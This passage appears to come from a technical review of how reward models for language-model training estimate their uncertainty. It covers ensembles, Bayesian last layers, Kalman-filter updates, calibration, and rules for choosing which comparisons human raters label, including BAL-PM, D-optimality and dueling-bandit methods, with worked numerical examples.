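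H is *entropy*, which measures in bits how unpredictable a choice is. For a choice between two options, one of which is preferred with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the choice is certain. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction. The expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the models' individual predictions, and it represents label noise. The mutual information is the total minus the expected entropy. It is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and it equals the average information one label would provide about which reward model is right.

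The table applies this to four reward models that are equally plausible.

| Predictions of the four models | Total (bits) | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The average prediction is 0.5 both when all four models predict 0.5 and when two predict 0.9 and two predict 0.1, so a developer who saw only the average could not distinguish these cases. In the first case, every model gives the same prediction, so a label can't favour one over another. In the second, a label is useful. If the rater picks the first response, the probability that the pair predicting 0.9 is right rises from 50% to 90%. This reduces the uncertainty about which pair is right from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits. When all four models predict 0.95, their predictions don't differ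 and there is little uncertainty about which response the rater will pick.

The same split works for variances. In the middle case, the label has a variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 is noise and 0.16 comes from differences between the models' predictions. Many systems use the variance of the predictions because it is easy to calculate.

The split has only two parts, so it can't separate all four sources of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, adopts the common assumption that each response has one fixed true score and that all the randomness is in the rater's choice. Under this assumption, clashes of values count as noise, as do carelessness and errors caused by the wrong formula. In the 70% cycle, the measured noise would be 1 bit, although the raters' choices have an entropy of only 0.88 bits. The mutual information is also zero whenever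 all the models make the same mistake, such as when four models all wrongly predict 0.95.

### What a full ensemble costs

An *ensemble* is a set of plausible reward models trained separately, usually from different random starting weights and sometimes on different samples of the labels. Five full-sized reward models need about five times as much storage as one, and about five times as much compute for training and scoring.

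Comparisons leave the overall level of the scores undetermined, so two members of an ensemble can give the same response very different scores and still predict the same preferences. A developer who measured uncertainty from the separate scores would then see a large disagreement that has no effect on the comparison. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a term to the training loss that keeps each member's scores centred near zero, a step it describes as crucial and often overlooked. Comparing the members' predicted probabilities also avoids the problem.

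### An early test with language models

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested whether an ensemble could choose useful comparisons for a language reward model. Christiano and colleagues had already used ensembles this way for robots and Atari games, but their networks started from random weights. Gleave and Irving started every member from the same pretrained language model, gave each a new last layer with random weights, and then trained each whole network on its own random half of the labels.

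The labels came from OpenAI's earlier work on summarizing Reddit posts, which had produced about 93,000 training comparisons. At each step, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for the one that seemed most informative, until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving tried three ways of choosing:

- take the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 0.5
- take the one on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most
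- pick a member at random and take the comparison to which it gave the highest reward.

Over five repeats with a model of 417 million parameters, none of these did significantly better than choosing at random.

The first method failed because it uses only total uncertainty, so it tends to pick comparisons on which raters choose almost at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that label noise varied so much between comparisons that it masked the epistemic uncertainty. But the variance method should have avoided that problem, so they checked whether the ensemble's disagreement predicted its errors.

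This required knowing the right probabilities, so they trained a reward model on the full set of human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then drew artificial labels from those probabilities and trained ensembles on part of the data. For each comparison, they measured how far the ensemble's prediction was from the truth and how much its members disagreed.

Disagreement among ensemble members predicted error better than chance, but poorly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Gleave and Irving estimated that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Larger language models did modestly better, but giving each member a different sample of labels made no significant difference.

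Gleave and Irving's explanation is that the ensemble members were too alike. Fine-tuning stays close to what the pretrained model has already learned, so it needs few labels, but the members also make similar mistakes. If the pretrained model represents two summaries in almost the same way, a new last layer is unlikely to separate them in any member. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several smaller language models instead, or building uncertainty into pretraining. They tested neither idea, so shared pretraining is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

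The experiment also had features that could hide a benefit. It covered one fairly narrow task, and the algorithm could choose only among existing pairs of summaries, not create more informative ones. Even with all the training labels, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with human raters only 62% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The weak correlation is therefore stronger evidence against this kind of ensemble than the failure to beat random choice is.

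### Small ensembles on a shared model

Most later methods for large reward models share even more between the members, because training a separate language model for each takes too much compute. The usual design runs the prompt and response through a single frozen language model, the *backbone*, which turns them into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Several small networks, or *heads*, then each turn that embedding into a score.

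*RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. On its smallest backbone, which has 600 million parameters, the heads add only about three million. The backbone runs once per response however many heads there are. To stop the heads from becoming identical, the training loss pulls each one towards its own random starting weights. Where there are few labels, the heads stay close to those weights and their predictions differ, but plentiful labels pull the predictions together.

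A small ensemble of this kind is one form of *epistemic neural network*, a network that takes an extra input, called an index, along with the text. Changing the index while keeping the text fixed gives a different plausible score, and the spread of these scores measures the uncertainty. In an ensemble of heads, the index selects which head produces the score. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) both use epistemic neural networks to decide which responses to show raters.

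The members can also differ throughout the network without being trained as full copies. One option is to train a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each member, and *RewardUQ* used eight of these. Another is *dropout*, which means training one network while switching off random units, then repeating the prediction with different units switched off. Both approaches took so much computing that *RewardUQ* tested them only on backbones of up to four billion parameters, compared with up to 32 billion for the frozen-backbone methods.

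### A Bayesian last layer

A *Laplace approximation* estimates uncertainty from a single trained model. Training finds the weights that best fit the labels, and the approximation measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from those values. If a change in the weights hardly affects the fit, the labels provide little information about that change, so the uncertainty is large.

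Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, explain that developers don't apply this calculation to a whole language model because it needs a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. Their reward model's backbone has 70 million weights, so the matrix would have about five thousand trillion entries. They apply the calculation only to the last layer, which has about 512 weights and needs around 260,000 entries.

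The last layer multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Let d be the difference between the embeddings of two responses. After labels on comparisons with differences d₁, d₂ and so on, the matrix is

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top},$$

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for comparison i and λ sets how firmly the prior holds the weights near zero. The standard deviation of the score gap on a new comparison is then

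$$\sqrt{d^{\top} H^{-1} d}.$$

Suppose an embedding contains two numbers, one for detail and one for warmth. Raters have labelled 100 comparisons in which the responses differed by 1 in detail and not at all in warmth, and the model predicts 0.5 for each. With λ = 1, the entry for detail is 1 + 100 × 0.25 = 26, while the entry for warmth is still 1. The standard deviation of the gap is about 0.2 for a new pair that differs only by 1 in detail, and 1 for a pair that differs only by 1 in warmth. The model is much less certain about warmth because none of the labelled comparisons varied it.

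*RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out the factor pᵢ(1−pᵢ), so that it can update the matrix without going through the old comparisons again. The uncertainty then depends only on which responses the raters compared, not on which they chose. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), the last-layer method needs only one pass through the network and one matrix multiplication for each response, whereas an ensemble needs a score from every member.

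But a last-layer method keeps the embedding fixed, so it can't represent uncertainty about a quality that the embedding leaves out. *RewardUQ* reports results consistent with this. It trained each type of model on three sets of comparisons, and scored it higher for being confident when right and lower for being confident when wrong. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but did worse than the ensemble of heads on one training set. The starting model often mattered more than the method. Both frozen-backbone methods improved considerably when the backbone had already been trained as a reward model on 26 million comparisons. With a general-purpose backbone, they did worse than the methods that adjust the whole network.

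### Updating the estimate after each label

An active learner has to revise its uncertainty after every label or batch of labels, and retraining an ensemble each time is slow. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) proposes PreferenceEKF, a method that updates the estimate without going back to earlier labels.

The method trains a small reward network briefly on eight labelled comparisons and saves its weights at intervals. It uses these snapshots to find the 200 directions in which the weights varied most, and assumes that the right weights can be reached by moving along some combination of them. This makes the uncertainty much smaller to store. The network has more than 4,000 weights, so a full table of their joint uncertainty would have at least 16 million entries, while a table for the 200 directions has 40,000.

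From then on, the method keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the 200 coordinates and updates it with an *extended Kalman filter*, a technique engineers use to track moving objects from noisy readings. Here, each label is one reading. The filter predicts the label, compares the prediction with the rater's choice, then shifts the distribution according to the error and narrows it.

A label does little to reduce the filter's uncertainty when the filter can already predict the answer. Suppose the only unknown is the score gap between two responses, estimated at 0 with a variance of 1, and the label-noise variance is 0.07, the value Zhou and Biyik use. The predicted probability that the rater chooses the first response is then 0.5. If the rater does choose it, the estimate rises to 0.94 and the variance falls to 0.53. If the estimate had started at 3 with the same variance, the predicted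 probability would have been 0.95, and one label would have lowered the variance only to 0.97.

The designer has to choose the noise value in advance, and Zhou and Biyik found their method sensitive to it. If the assumed noise is too low and the starting uncertainty too high, the model overfits the first few labels. With the opposite settings, it barely learns. How the method divides uncertainty between ignorance and noise therefore depends partly on what the designer assumed.

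Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, with artificial labels and 60 queries per task. A run took about 12 minutes. An ensemble of five networks took roughly five times as long, and a Laplace approximation over the whole network took nearly six hours. The method was faster partly because the experiment had the other methods retrain on all earlier labels after every query. But when Zhou and Biyik limited the other methods to the same amount of computation, those that relied on ordinary gradient training failed to learn the preferences.

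PreferenceEKF also learned from fewer labels than most of its rivals, but probably not because it chose better queries. On a measure of how quickly predictions improved, PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05 when both chose their own queries. It beat PreferenceEKF with random queries by only 0.01, which was not statistically significant, so even the random version did better than the ensemble. With labels from real crowd workers, choosing queries did not help any of the methods. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the raters, since their method assumes a single rater. They also say it is unclear whether the method will work for reward models the size of language models.

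### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often things happen. Among the comparisons for which it predicts 0.7, raters should prefer the first response 70% of the time. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, is the average gap between predicted and actual frequency across groups of predictions with similar probabilities.

An ensemble of reward models can be well calibrated and still estimate epistemic uncertainty poorly. Its calibration depends only on the average prediction, which is the same whether four models all predict 0.5 or two predict 0.9 and two predict 0.1. In Gleave and Irving's experiments, the predicted probabilities were well calibrated even though disagreement among the models was a poor guide to error.

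Recent work shows that reward models can be well calibrated on benchmarks, but this depends on how developers train and adjust them. *RewardUQ* found errors mostly below 10 percentage points, with little difference between methods. Its smaller models mostly predicted values near 0.5 and tended to be slightly overconfident on more extreme predictions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an error of 26.7% for a general language model used as a judge, and 5.2% for the best version of a model trained to assign probabilities to quality levels.

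*WildReward* (2026) reports an error of only 2.8% after fitting two numbers that rescale score gaps into probabilities. It fitted them on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. This kind of rescaling can correct overconfidence, but it doesn't change the order of the scores or show where the model lacks labels. The result applies to responses like those in the benchmark, and a policy may produce different ones as it trains.

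Some miscalibration comes from the labels. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* points out that a response preferred by 51% of raters and one preferred by 99% can receive the same label, because the data record only the winner. It recommends training on the strength of the preference, using a loss that penalizes the squared difference between the predicted and recorded probabilities. Judge models can easily supply those probabilities, but a judge's stated confidence is not the share of people who would agree. Keeping every rater's vote would also preserve the strength of the preference, since the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss fits the difference between the two responses' rewards to the proportion of votes.

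Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, compared calibration with accuracy for reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of four responses. More accurate models were usually better calibrated. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting irrelevant answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest this is because a small error can make a mathematical answer wrong, while relevance and safety vary by degree, which a model's confidence can reflect.

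## Choosing comparisons to improve the reward model

A developer usually has far more comparisons than raters have time to label. One sensible aim is to use a given number of labels to train the reward model that best predicts how raters would judge new comparisons.

The developer starts with a *pool* of unlabelled comparisons. A selection rule uses the current reward model to score each comparison, and raters label those with the highest scores. The developer then refits the reward model and repeats the process. The aim of improving the reward model gives equal weight to every comparison in the test set, even if the policy would never write either response. Rules adapted from bandit problems aim for a better policy instead, so they concentrate on responses that the policy might write.

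### Asking where the ensemble disagrees

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the labels collected so far. The system drew about ten candidate pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour for every pair it showed a rater. Each reward model predicted which clip the rater would prefer, and the system showed raters the pairs on which these predictions varied most.

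Christiano and colleagues tested this rule by replacing it with random choice and leaving everything else the same. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement made the trained agent perform worse. The labels were artificial and always favoured the clip with the higher true reward, so inconsistent raters can't explain the harm. The test measured the agent's performance, not the accuracy of the reward models. They called the rule a crude approximation and suggested choosing queries by the expected value of their information, which they left to later work.

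Part of the problem may be that the queries are too alike. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning, found that an implementation of the method gave very different results across random seeds, and suggested this similarity as the cause. The clips come from a policy that is learning to maximise its predicted reward, so they become more alike as the policy settles into one way of behaving. One proposed fix was to slow the policy's learning.

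With robots, clip length may matter more than which clips the rater sees. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips improved the reward model more per comparison, though less per frame. *LEMUR* (2026) compared choosing pairs at random with choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. Choosing uncertain pairs gave a modest gain, but the amount of behaviour each query covered mattered much more.

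### Information gain and the trouble with batches

A developer can also choose comparisons by their *information gain*, which is the mutual information from the entropy split. Researchers call this rule BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement).

Information gain doesn't always rank comparisons the same way as the variance rule. Suppose two equally plausible reward models predict probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 that the rater will prefer the first response in one comparison, and 0.98 and 0.58 in another. The variance is 0.04 in both cases, but the information gain is 0.12 bits for the first comparison and 0.20 bits for the second. The second is higher because the model that predicts 0.98 leaves only a 2% chance that the rater will prefer the other response. If the rater does prefer it, the probability that this model is right falls from 50% to about 5%.

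Information gain works as intended if the developer refits the reward model after every label. In real projects, developers send raters hundreds of comparisons at once, and the rule then scores each comparison as though it were the only one. The table shows the resulting problem in an example with four equally plausible reward models.

| Comparison | Predictions of the four models | Information gain on its own (bits) | Gain once the first comparison has a label |
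|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.53 | |
| Near-duplicate of the first | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated to the first | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

All three comparisons have the same score, so the rule is as likely to add the near-duplicate to the batch as the unrelated comparison, even though the unrelated one is worth more than twice as much. In a large pool, similar comparisons get similar scores, so the top of the list fills up with comparisons that resemble each other.

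Scoring whole batches would solve this, but there are too many batches to score. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) chose 320 comparisons at a time from a pool of about 92,000, which allows more than 10^900 batches. Even methods that build a batch one comparison at a time, scoring each addition jointly with those already chosen, take too much computation at this scale. With plain information gain, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

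### Spreading the batch over different prompts

Melo and colleagues' method, BAL-PM, adds a term that rewards prompts unlike those already chosen. A frozen language model turns each prompt into an embedding, and the method scores each comparison as

$$U(x,y_1,y_2) + \beta\,\big[\log D(x) - \psi(n(x)+1)\big].$$

U is the information gain, estimated from an ensemble of small networks on top of the frozen model. D(x) measures how isolated the prompt is, using the distance to its 13th-nearest neighbour among all available prompts, and n(x) is the number of chosen prompts within that distance. The digamma function, ψ, grows roughly like a logarithm, so the first nearby choice lowers the bracket by 1, the second by 1/2 and the third by 1/3.

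The method adds comparisons to the batch one at a time. After each choice it updates only the counts, which is quick, and leaves the information gains unchanged. Choosing a comparison therefore lowers the scores of its near-duplicates immediately, before any rater has answered.

Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on the human labels from OpenAI's summarization work, which Gleave and Irving had used without finding any benefit from active learning. The pool held summaries of Reddit posts. One test set contained other Reddit summaries, and another contained summaries of news articles. They scored the reward model by how much probability it gave to the raters' actual choices, averaged over five repeats.

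BAL-PM matched random choice with 33% fewer labels on the Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on the news articles. Information gain alone was no better than random choice on Reddit, though it helped on news. BAL-PM also beat three randomised versions of information gain, in which a high score makes a comparison more likely to enter the batch but doesn't guarantee it. On Reddit, the reduction in labels was about the same when the frozen model had 70 or 140 billion parameters instead of seven billion.

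Removing either of the two terms made the results worse. Replacing information gain with total uncertainty also made them much worse, probably because of label noise.

These savings are the best sign so far that active learning can work with real human labels, but the experiment favoured BAL-PM in two ways. The pool had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so each appeared in six or seven comparisons, which gave BAL-PM a lot of repetition to avoid. A developer who writes a new prompt for every comparison would probably save less. Melo and colleagues also used a separate set of 33,083 labelled comparisons to set β and decide when to stop training. A developer who is short of labels would not have such a set, which is larger than the roughly 24,000 labels the method itself collected.

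The method also depends on the embeddings. If nonsensical prompts are scattered widely in the embedding space, each looks new and gets a high score. Melo and colleagues did not train a policy with the resulting reward models.

### How different the two responses should be

Statisticians have long studied which measurements to take when each one is expensive, a subject they call *optimal experimental design*. Much of it rests on *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely a set of observations determines the unknown numbers in a model. For a reward model whose last layer is a weighted sum, one comparison contributes

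$$p(1-p)\, d\, d^{\top},$$

where d is the difference between the two responses' embeddings and p is the probability that a rater prefers the first. The Bayesian last layer's matrix H adds up the same terms.

Suppose the responses differ in only one quality, which has a weight of 1. The score gap is then d, and the information is p(1−p)d².

| Difference d | Probability p | p(1−p) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
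| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

A comparison gives little information when the responses are almost identical, because even a large error in the weight would hardly change the prediction. It also gives fairly little when they are very different, because the rater's answer is nearly certain in advance. The information peaks at a difference of about 2.4, where raters choose the better response 92% of the time. If we chose pairs with predictions near 0.5, we would pick the one with a difference of 0.1, which is the least informative of the four.

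When the reward depends on several qualities, two responses can be very different and still closely matched overall. Suppose one response is 4 points higher in detail and the other is 4 points higher in warmth, with both qualities weighted equally. Raters are evenly split, and the information about how they trade detail against warmth is 0.25 × (4² + 4²) = 8, far more than for any comparison in the table. The best comparisons are therefore often between responses with different strengths.

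The developer adds up the contributions of the comparisons in each possible batch and chooses the batch whose total has the largest determinant, a rule called *D-optimality*. Repeating similar comparisons raises the determinant less than adding different ones. In the earlier example, 100 labelled comparisons varied only in detail, and the matrix had an entry of 26 for detail and 1 for warmth, so its determinant was 26. Another comparison of that kind would raise the determinant to 26.25. One that varied by 1 in warmth instead, also with a prediction of 0.5, would raise it to 32.5.

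D-optimality is closely related to information gain. If the uncertainty about the last layer's weights follows a bell curve, a larger determinant means lower entropy, so the rule chooses the batch that provides the most information about those weights.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied D-optimality to the last layer of a small network that scored embeddings from a language model. In each round they drew 500 prompts, built 20,000 candidate comparisons from them and chose 125 to 1,000 of these comparisons to label. Finding the batch with the largest determinant is again too slow, so they scored each comparison by roughly how much the determinant would fall if it were removed from the full candidate set. A comparison with many near-duplicates gets a low score because the others provide almost the same information.

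One study compared eight selection rules using three language models with two to eight billion parameters and Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. The rules included two versions of D-optimality, one of which counts earlier labels. Others chose comparisons with predictions near 0.5, chose those with the largest score gaps, or maximised the determinant without the factor p(1−p). The study measured how well each reward model ranked 500 responses to a new prompt, and how good its top choice was. The two versions of D-optimality did best and varied least between runs. D-optimality also did better with smaller batches, which require more frequent retraining, but retraining the reward model took only minutes.

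All the labels came from existing reward models instead of people, so they lacked the disagreements and cycles found in human preferences. The results are good evidence that D-optimality suits data that fit the Bradley-Terry model, but weaker evidence that it would reduce the number of human labels needed.

The same caution applies to a second finding in the published version, *Active Reward Modeling*. Comparing responses to *different* prompts improved learning under every selection rule, most of all under the rule that chooses comparisons with predictions near 0.5. This makes sense in principle, because comparing responses to the same prompt leaves the overall level of that prompt's scores undetermined. But a person may find it hard to say whether a poem written for one user is better than code written for another, even though a reward model can easily compare their scores. Shen and colleagues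 accept that such comparisons make sense only if people judge all responses on one common scale.

### Stopping once the order is clear

D-optimality keeps reducing uncertainty about a score gap even when it is already clear which response is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels if the aim is to predict which response people prefer. They propose asking only about comparisons where the better response is still in doubt.

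Their simpler method gives each comparison a *confidence interval*, a range that very probably contains the true gap between the two responses' scores. If the range includes zero, either response could be the better one. The method asks for the comparison whose interval would have to shrink the most on each side to exclude zero. This amount is half the interval's width minus the size of the estimated gap.

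| Estimated gap | Confidence interval | Half-width minus gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 5 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | −0.05 |

Selecting by the widest interval would choose the comparison with a gap of 3, and selecting by the prediction closest to 0.5 would choose the one with a gap of 0.1. Both would waste a label because the order is already clear in each case. Zhao and Jun's rule chooses the comparison with a gap of 0.5.

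They show how large the saving can be with an idealised example of k comparisons, each testing a different quality. The score gap is 1 in all but one, where it is a small number ε. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a rule that selects the comparison with the widest interval needs k/ε² labels to get every order right, because it gives every comparison as many labels as the hardest one needs. Zhao and Jun's rule needs k + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000.

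They also designed a more elaborate method with a guarantee that adapts to how hard the comparisons are. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case, so they promised no saving when most comparisons were easy. The main quantity in the new one is

$$\rho^* = \min_{q}\, \max_{d}\, \frac{d^{\top} H(q)^{-1} d}{(d^{\top} w)^2}.$$

Here q is the share of labels that goes to each comparison, H(q) is the resulting Fisher information per label, and w is the true set of weights. The numerator is the squared uncertainty about a score gap, and the denominator is the true gap squared. The hardest comparison has the largest ratio, and the best plan divides the labels to make that ratio as small as possible. Because w is unknown, the method works in rounds. Each round estimates w from the labels so far and drops comparisons whose order has become clear.

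With high probability, the method gets every order right after a number of labels roughly proportional to ρ*, ignoring logarithmic factors and some further terms, including the labels used in a warm-up phase. Zhao and Jun also proved a lower limit on the number of labels any equally reliable method needs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the ρ* term is at most about 1.2 times this limit when no true score gap exceeds 2, and at most about 19 times when gaps go up to 5.

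The guarantee relies on strong assumptions. The score gap must be an exact weighted sum of known features, raters must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and no two responses can be exactly tied. The developer must also know in advance roughly how predictable the easiest comparison is. Raters then have to relabel every comparison from the main rounds, because the statistical bound doesn't hold for labels that influenced which comparisons came next.

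The simpler rule has no such general guarantee, but Zhao and Jun tested it on human labels from Anthropic's dataset, using embeddings from a two-billion-parameter model. They chose comparisons in batches of 50 and repeated the experiment 50 times. Reward models trained on the simpler rule's comparisons predicted held-out choices more accurately than those trained using any of the five alternatives. D-optimality started well but levelled off, while choosing comparisons with predicted probabilities near 0.5 started slowly and caught up later. When the reward models picked the best of eight responses to new prompts, two larger reward models rated the simpler rule's picks highest on average. Its lead over D-optimality was small, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

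The aim itself is more doubtful. The number of labels needed to settle the order of two responses grows with one over the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap quadruples the number. A method that must get every order right will use most of its labels on near-ties, where choosing the wrong response does the least harm. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank the second-best response above the third, as well as pick the best. But they leave open how much a better reward model would improve the trained policy.

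### Writing comparisons instead of selecting them

A selection rule can only choose from the comparisons in the pool, so it can't find a mistake in the reward model that none of them exposes. A developer can instead train a policy to produce comparisons worth labelling. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) took a step in this direction by adding the disagreement among an ensemble of reward models to an agent's reward, so that the agent tried behaviour whose reward was uncertain.

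*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (October 2026) describes a leader-follower game for this purpose. The leader writes a response, and the follower reads it and writes an alternative. Five preference models then predict which response is better. The follower's reward is the variance of the five predictions, and the leader's reward is the negative of that variance. Each policy also has a KL penalty to keep its responses sensible.

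The leader works against finding disagreements in order to keep the follower from relying on quirks of one fixed set of responses. In a test of whether responses obeyed checkable instructions, a follower trained against a learning leader fulfilled every instruction in 35% of prompts, compared with 28% for one trained against a fixed leader.

The game depends on disagreement between the preference models being a sign of error. The experiment tested this using a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in place of human raters. Each preference model had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from a separate set of about 10,000 of the judge's labels. On 37,614 new comparisons, the models' average prediction matched the judge's choice 92.0% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where their predictions varied least. The match rate fell steadily to 59.4% in the tenth where they varied most.

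Even so, variance was only a moderate guide to individual errors. A randomly chosen wrong prediction had higher variance than a randomly chosen correct one 67% of the time (an AUROC of 0.670), against 50% by chance. A simpler measure, how close the average prediction was to 0.5, did slightly better at 0.707, though some of its advantage may come from near-ties, where errors are common but harmless. It would also work badly as the follower's reward, because the follower could earn the maximum by copying the leader's response. Every model would then predict exactly 0.5, which gives a variance of zero.

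Training made the two policies produce more disagreement. A comparison counted as high-variance if it reached a level that only 10% of comparisons from the untrained policies reached. After training, 33.7% reached it. The judge then labelled 1,600 comparisons from each pair of policies, answering 11 times per comparison.

| | Untrained policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| High variance and a confirmed error | 4.4% | 9.6% |
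| The same, where the judge clearly preferred one response | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| All errors, whatever the variance | 34.3% | 19.4% |

The share of comparisons that were both high in variance and wrong more than doubled. But comparisons from the untrained policies had more errors overall, so a developer who labelled comparisons at random would find more mistakes among those. Two responses from the same untrained model may often be close in quality, which makes it hard to predict which is better.

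Selecting by variance doesn't reverse this. About a tenth of the untrained policies' comparisons have high variance, so a rate of 4.4% implies that roughly 44% of those are errors, compared with 29.7% for the trained policies. For clear preferences, the figures are about 26% and 22%, a difference small enough that it could be chance. The game therefore reduces the number of comparisons a developer must generate to find a given number of errors, but apparently not the number raters must label. Since generating a response costs much less than a human label, it may be cheaper to have an untrained model generate ten comparisons and send the one with the highest variance to a rater.

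The game also misses errors that all five models share. About half of the errors in the trained policies' comparisons fell below the variance threshold. All the preference models started as copies of the same language model, which probably makes shared errors more common. Gleave and Irving suspected the same of their own ensemble.

Nobody has tested whether retraining the preference models on the comparisons from this game makes them more accurate. Comparisons that expose errors may not be the best ones to learn from, particularly if they involve unusual responses that a normal policy would never write.

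## Choosing comparisons to improve the policy

A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy, because a trained policy rarely writes the responses that score lowest. For example, if the reference model writes three responses equally often and their scores are 2, 1.8 and −2, the exact solution of the RLHF objective with β = 1 gives the worst response a probability of 1%. If that response's true score is −1, the correct probability is still only 3%. The same one-point error matters much more for the best response. If its true score is 3 instead of 2, its probability should be 76% instead of 54%.

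Labels that correct the scores of obviously bad responses therefore usually do little to improve the policy, unless the reward model scores those responses highly, in which case training would teach the policy to produce them. A developer who wants a better policy should ask about responses that might be the best, including any that the reward model may be overrating.

### Prompts, pairs and regret

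Researchers usually study this problem as a *contextual dueling bandit*. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among slot machines with unknown payouts, like the one in Chan and colleagues' work. In the dueling version, a player picks two machines at a time and finds out only which did better. "Contextual" means that the situation changes from round to round. For a language model, each round has three steps:

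1. A prompt arrives.
2. The agent, meaning the policy and any reward model together, chooses two responses.
3. A rater picks one of them, and sometimes picks the worse one.

*Regret* measures what the agent loses by not yet knowing the best response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, define the regret of one round as

$$R = r(x, y^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(x,y_1) + r(x,y_2)\big],$$

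where y* is the best response to prompt x. Suppose three responses, A, B and C, have true scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 0. Showing A and B then costs 0.1, while showing B and C costs 1.1. An agent that always picked its pairs at random would lose 0.73 per round on average, however many labels it collected. An agent that learns should lose less and less.

Regret during labelling matters when the people comparing the responses also need to use them. ChatGPT sometimes asks its users to choose between two answers, and both should be good because the user needs one of them. Paid raters don't need the responses, so a developer can show them poor ones if this leads to a better final policy. Liu and colleagues match these cases to two standard bandit problems. The first is *explore and exploit*, where the regret of every round counts, and the second is *best-arm identification*, where only the quality of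 the final choice counts. Serving users while learning from them resembles the full assistance game, and hiring raters resembles the version with separate phases for communicating and acting.

### Three responses and several rules

Suppose the reward model scores the same three responses with uncertainty, giving A 2.0 ± 0.2, B 1.8 ± 0.8 and C 0.0 ± 0.3. A is reliably good, B could be better than A or much worse, and C is almost certainly poor.

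These ranges imply a range for each win probability. A's probability of beating B is highest, at σ(1.2) = 0.77, if A's score is 2.2 and B's is 1.0. It is lowest, at σ(−0.8) = 0.31, if A's score is 1.8 and B's is 2.6.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Predicted chance that the first wins | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.31 to 0.77 |
| B against C | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.67 to 0.95 |
| A against C | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

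*Pure exploration*, or *infomax*, selects the pair with the widest range, which is A and B. Some versions use the variance of an ensemble's predictions instead of the range.

*Double Thompson sampling* reaches the same pair in a different way. It draws one plausible score for each response and takes the response with the highest score. It then redraws all the scores until a different response scores highest, and takes that one as the second. With an ensemble, each draw uses the scores of one member picked at random. If the ranges above are the standard deviations of independent bell curves, A scores highest in about 60% of draws, B in about 40% and C almost never, so the method nearly always compares A with B.

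The two rules choose different comparisons if the policy also writes two bad responses, D and E, each with a score of −2.0 ± 1.0. D's chance of beating E could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88, the widest range of any pair, so pure exploration picks D and E. Double Thompson sampling hardly ever picks them, because D or E would have the highest score in fewer than one draw in 10,000.

Double Thompson sampling makes the better choice here. If the agent had to pick one response now, it would pick A and expect a score of 2.0. Knowing the exact scores of A and B would raise the expected score to 2.24, because the agent could switch to B whenever B was better. Knowing the exact scores of D and E would hardly raise it at all.

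*Boltzmann exploration* picks each response with probability proportional to exp(estimated score/τ), where a small τ strongly favours the top scores. It would also usually compare A with B, but it would keep doing so even after thousands of labels had settled which was better, because its probabilities don't depend on how uncertain the scores are.

### Searching a fixed model's responses

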